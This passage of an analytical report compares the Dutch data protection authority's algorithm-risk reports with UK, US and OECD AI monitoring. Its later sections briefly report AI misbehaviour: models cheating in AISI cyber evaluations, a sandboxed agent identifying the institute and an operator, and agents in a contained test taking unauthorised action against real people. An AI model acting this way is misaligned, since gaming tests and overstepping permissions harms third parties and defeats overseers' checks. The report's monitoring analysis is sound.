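The cabinet's reply to RAN 4 is the best evidence of how the government receives the AP's advice. The letter from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, the interior ministry, agrees with almost everything. The state secretary calls the reports a good gauge that allows the cabinet to adjust its policy where necessary. The main replies were:

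- **Registration.** Central government bodies had agreed to register all high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, and ministries had sent parliament their plans for other algorithms with a large impact. The state secretary was also exploring whether to make registration compulsory.
- **Chatbots.** The AP had tested nine apps for friendship or mental health, found that they hardly ever referred users in a crisis to official help, and asked for more research. The state secretary answered that nobody was researching chatbots specifically for therapy in mental health care. The letter points instead to the AI Act's transparency rules and to a subsidy for validating language models in health care.
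- **Standards.** The government would take European standards into account in its Algoritmekader, a guide to the rules and good practice for public bodies, and would work on common norms that auditors can check.
- **Supervision.** Parliament would hear more in the autumn of 2025. Supervisors would then assess what their new tasks would cost.

Most of this was already under way, so the letter is little help in judging what the AP's advice changed. The AP had asked for new research into therapy chatbots but got no commitment. The cabinet later ended its study of compulsory registration by listing what it was already doing instead. A public consultation on algorithmic decisions by government also ended without concrete steps. In RAN 6 the AP calls both outcomes missed chances and asks the next cabinet to put compulsory registration in its coalition agreement.

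It is unclear whether the cabinet has replied to RAN 5 or RAN 6. The agenda for the Tweede Kamer's June 2026 debate listed six government letters, and none was a reply to either edition. But the debate was mainly about data breaches, so this is weak evidence that no reply exists.

In RAN 6, the AP also asked for attention to responsible use as the government expands its use of AI, and for a quick implementing law with lasting funding. It wrote that the government had not yet arranged funding for the AP to prepare for AI supervision in 2026 or to carry it out afterwards. A decision was due in the second quarter. The AP considered it unwise to invest in the AI factory but not in the supervision needed for responsible use.

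Parliament discussed capacity. Talks with national supervisors about the EU's proposals on 29 April 2026 covered the subject, according to a document in the Staten-Generaal's records. In the June debate, a member for JA21 asked whether the AP had enough staff and technical expertise for both privacy and AI, and how the government measures whether supervision protects people better. El Boujdaini asked what the AP would need to supervise proactively.

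The September budget made the AP's cut for 2027 €3.8 million smaller than the government had planned a year earlier, but the AP's budget will still fall to €49.4 million by 2030. That is about half of the €100 million the AP says it needs, Monterie reports. These amounts cover the whole authority, so they don't show how much will be left for the DCA or for supervising the AI Act.

The AP also opposed delaying the Act, without success. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the delay as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. In RAN 6 the AP objected that a pause would make suppliers and users feel less urgency, and that uncertainty could slow innovation. It still allowed for a partial delay until mid-2027. However, one box in the same edition gives August 2026 as the date the rules for recruitment systems start to apply, without mentioning any delay.

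The EU has since approved a longer postponement. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they will apply from 2 August 2028. These dates come from *brAInfood*, a timeline that the Flemish knowledge centre Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij published in August 2026.

The same amendment weakened a duty that the AP had made a theme of RAN 4. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that support their learning. But the EU also added a ban on AI systems for generating intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban starts on 2 December 2026 and also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. In RAN 6 the AP had noted that harmful nude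 images were still common. Providers may now also process sensitive personal data to detect bias in any AI system, if there is no other way to detect it. This could help them test recruitment software for discrimination.

Supervision in the Netherlands was still lagging. In RAN 5, PPC Land reported, the AP expected a sandbox to open by August 2026, where AI providers could get help with the rules. In RAN 6 it warned that the sandbox could not start without the implementing law and adequate funding. By August 2026 the AP was still only the intended supervisor for most high-risk systems, according to Monterie. It had nevertheless started a pilot in which public bodies and companies that provide public services could practise assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights, with the European template and feedback from the AP.

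## How it differs from monitoring in other countries

The best-documented government efforts to monitor AI in the UK and the US are narrower than the RAN. Some test particular models, and others study new technologies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects reports of AI incidents from around the world.

### Four other efforts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that has tested the most advanced AI models since November 2023. At first it shared its results mainly with the government and AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025, after testing more than 30 models, it published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report's subjects include cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according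 to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, is the AP's closest counterpart in this comparison. Its Tech Horizons series picks out technologies that the ICO expects to matter within a few years. The latest edition, *Tech Horizons report 2025* (2025), covers connected transport, quantum sensing, digital health care and synthetic media. The ICO called the first edition annual, but the three editions date from 2022, 2024 and 2025. The ICO also publishes longer Tech Futures reports, each on a single technology. By September 2026 a new Information Commission was replacing the ICO, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point* (2026), so the series may change again.

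In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates individual models and publishes evaluations as models appear. The OECD's monitor instead finds incidents and hazards in the news through Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

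| Series | Publisher and its powers | What it monitors | Main evidence | Frequency | Does it rate progress? | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAN | AP; can investigate and fine under privacy law | Algorithms and AI in the Netherlands, and how well the country manages them | Published sources, other supervisors, conversations, some of its own tests | Twice a year | Yes, on nine pillars | Organisations, policymakers, the public |
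| Frontier AI Trends Report | AISI; no power to fine, works with companies voluntarily | Abilities and safeguards of advanced models | Its own tests | First edition December 2025; separate results most months | Tracks models over time, but does not rate the country | Governments, industry, the public |
| Tech Horizons | ICO; can investigate and fine under privacy law | New technologies that affect personal data | Analysis of likely uses and risks | Three editions from 2022 to 2025 | No | Mainly organisations that develop or use the technology |
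| Model evaluations | CAISI; no power to fine | Individual AI models | Benchmarks and its own tests | As models appear | Compares models with each other | US government and industry |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD; no power over companies | Incidents and hazards worldwide | News reports | Continuous | No | Mainly policymakers |

### A country, a model or an event

AISI's findings about a model are as useful in the Netherlands as in the UK, as long as Dutch users have the same version with the same safeguards. But testing models would not have prevented the childcare benefits scandal. The tax administration's risk-scoring algorithm was far less advanced than frontier AI, and much of the harm came from what officials did to the parents. The AP looks for that kind of failure because it starts from fundamental rights and public values, and it can find such failures even when the algorithm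 is simple.

The technical institutes have the advantage in measurement. CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The comparison used nine benchmarks in five areas and placed the model roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, Digital Today reports. Other researchers can dispute the choice of benchmarks or rerun some of them, but they have no such way to check the colours in the AP's control overview.

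Even so, such numbers depend a good deal on the test, so a reader who prefers AISI's figures to the AP's colours still has to check how AISI obtained them. In July 2026 AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another open model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months before them. CAISI found a larger gap, but it tested a wider mix of abilities while AISI tested only cyber abilities, so both can be right. AISI also found that changing how much computing power an agent can use changes its measured ability, and even how fast the frontier appears to move. In the same month it reported cheating by models in all of its cyber evaluations.

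AISI and the AP also differ in their access to AI systems. AISI depends on voluntary cooperation, but this gives it early access to models. In November 2025, for example, it reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The AP can use its legal powers to investigate an organisation, but it had no more access to the recruitment tool it tried out than an employer would.

CAISI's work also serves a national purpose that the RAN does not have. In NIST's announcement of a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it as a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that American AI dominates. In 2026 CAISI assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The framing affects which questions come first, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong. AISI took part in the Kimi K3 assessment and reported that the model trailed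 the leading closed American ones on cyber ability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In RAN 6, by contrast, the AP treats the race between countries as part of the problem, because it shifts attention from safety to competitive position.

Some American work comes closer to the RAN's subject. NIST's report AI 800-4 draws on practitioner workshops and a literature review to describe how organisations monitor AI after deployment and where they struggle. The report is useful for someone setting up monitoring, but it doesn't rate how well the US is doing.

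Like the AP, the ICO is concerned with rights, but it looks only at personal data. Its Tech Horizons report can therefore cover quantum sensing, which need not involve AI, but would have little reason to cover a crash caused by trading algorithms. The ICO also looks two to seven years ahead, while the AP mostly describes the past half-year. They sometimes raise similar concerns. The ICO warns that people find it harder to discover who handles their data as more parties help to build a technology, and the AP calls unclear ownership in AI supply chains an obstacle to managing risk. The ICO offers help to innovators, for example through its sandbox, while the AP spends more of its effort making recommendations to the government.

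The OECD's monitor can track incidents far more consistently than the AP can. It groups articles about the same incident into one event, which should keep a widely reported scandal from being counted dozens of times. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, the OECD paper that the AP used for RAN 6, sorts the reports into 14 themes. Some themes rise or fall steadily, while others fluctuate. According to the AP's summary, election interference fluctuates, with peaks around events such as the Romanian elections of 2024. Coverage of some growing themes more than doubled in three years. Reports about the labour market are still few but increasing.

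The OECD's incident monitoring relies on news reports. According to its *AI Incidents* page, the media and academic publications probably cover only a small subset of incidents. A model that selects the wrong tax returns may never make the news, and the people whose returns it selects may not know that a model was involved. The AP could investigate the tax administration without waiting for press coverage of a victim, but it can investigate only a few organisations.

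### AI agents: advice and measurements

RAN 6 and AISI's work both cover AI agents. The AP begins with how widely agents are used, citing a McKinsey survey of almost 2,000 organisations. Most were already experimenting with agents, although practical use lagged behind expectations. The AP gives no figure for the Netherlands. It also observes that companies advertise "agents" that may be no more than existing chatbots. This is also a reason for caution about the survey, since some of the organisations may have counted such chatbots as agents.

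For the near future, the AP relies on product announcements. Google and OpenAI were building agents into browsers and working on agents that can pay for things, so the AP expects people to encounter agents without looking for them. This inference doesn't need a survey, because many people will get an agent when a supplier builds one into software they already have.

The AP then explains why the features that make agents useful also make them risky. An agent that books a haircut, for instance, has to see the user's calendar. Suppliers tell their customers to build guardrails themselves, which the AP takes as a sign of how hard it is to design safeguards that work for every use. The AP advises limiting an agent's task, its access to data and the actions it may take. Where several agents share a job, such as arranging transport, a hotel and payments for one trip, the organisation should secure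 each agent and check how they behave together.

In the chapter on systemic risks, the AP gives the example of agents that manage cloud infrastructure and all shift capacity at the same moment during a disruption. Their reactions reinforce each other until services in several sectors fail. The AP recommends human approval for critical decisions, built-in stops, stress tests and an up-to-date record of what each agent may do. It also suggests limiting agents' access to outside sources, because there is no robust defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

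The advice is sensible, but the AP overstates the evidence for a chain reaction among agents. It calls such scenarios "not hypothetical" because the technology is developing quickly. Fast development makes them more plausible but doesn't show that one has happened, and the AP describes no case.

In a study from early 2026, AISI tested seven language models on two simulated computer networks and recorded how far each got through a long, multi-step attack. In May it reported that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months, that the doubling had sped up, and that recent models were above the earlier trend. RAN 6 has no comparable measurements. A policymaker could learn from it that agents are becoming more capable, but not how quickly, and the speed matters when a law takes years to prepare.

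Another AISI study, *How are AI Agents used?*, is closer to the AP's own question. It analysed 177,000 tools made for agents (software that an agent can use to do something) to work out which tasks agents perform. This avoids McKinsey's problem of asking organisations about themselves. The evidence is still indirect, because a tool may exist without anyone relying on it for an important decision. Nor can a Dutch citizen use the study to find out whether an agent handled their application.

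Both bodies also dealt with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that was spreading fast when the AP warned of its security risks in early 2026. In April AISI described running OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, on its own research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Although AISI isn't a privacy regulator, its finding concerns personal data and supports the AP's warning better than anything in RAN 6. AISI tested one agent in one unusual environment, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary users would have the same trouble.

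AISI later had a more serious case during a routine cyber test of its own in 2026. The test was supposed to be contained, but agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI disclosed the incident, and in October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had behaved this way. The incident fit the AP's argument in February that agents can pursue their goals by unexpected routes and need stops from the start.

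AISI's tests don't establish who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake, or what someone can do about a decision they disagree with. These questions fall mostly to the AP, which raises the question of responsibility but doesn't answer it in detail. The ICO's Tech Futures report on agents, published in January 2026, deals with responsibility better and sets out where data protection law is hard to apply. When several companies supply parts of an agent, for instance, it can be unclear which of them is legally responsible for the data. An organisation may also define an agent's purpose so broadly that almost any use of data seems to fit.

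The ICO's main finding is that a system's design affects how the law applies and how people can use their rights. This leads to much the same practical advice as the AP's, which is to give the agent a clear purpose and not connect it to databases it doesn't need. The ICO gives more of the legal reasoning and adds four scenarios for the next two to five years. Like the AP, it offers no measurements of its own in the report's summary.

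The Dutch government cited the AP's warning when discussing experimental AI assistants in written answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), and named unclear responsibility, privacy and cyber security as risks. AISI's figures might have given those answers more weight, but the AP's warning had the advantage of coming from a regulator that parliament already knew.

### Is the RAN unusual?

In the second edition of the RAN, *AI and Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands winter 2023 2024* (2024), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) writes that the Netherlands aims to be a global leader in the careful control of algorithms and AI, and offers the AP's regular analyses as an example. This comes close to claiming that nobody else publishes such analyses, but it is an ambition stated by an interested party.

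The ICO is a partial counterexample. It was publishing a recurring report on technology risks in 2022, a year before the first RAN, and it is also a data protection regulator writing for outside organisations. Its report on agents came out slightly before RAN 6. The law firm A&O Shearman's client note *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* discusses that report under the heading "First data protection regulatory report", though a heading is weak evidence that it was the first worldwide.

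Other privacy regulators also scan for new risks. The RAN is unusual because it combines a half-yearly schedule, a scope that runs from fixed rules to neural networks in every sector, and a public rating of the country's own performance. Neither the ICO nor any of the other three bodies does all three. The French and Spanish data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor also publish on new technology, and one of them may have something closer to the RAN than Tech Horizons is. Calling the RAN unique would require a proper survey of Europe's regulators.
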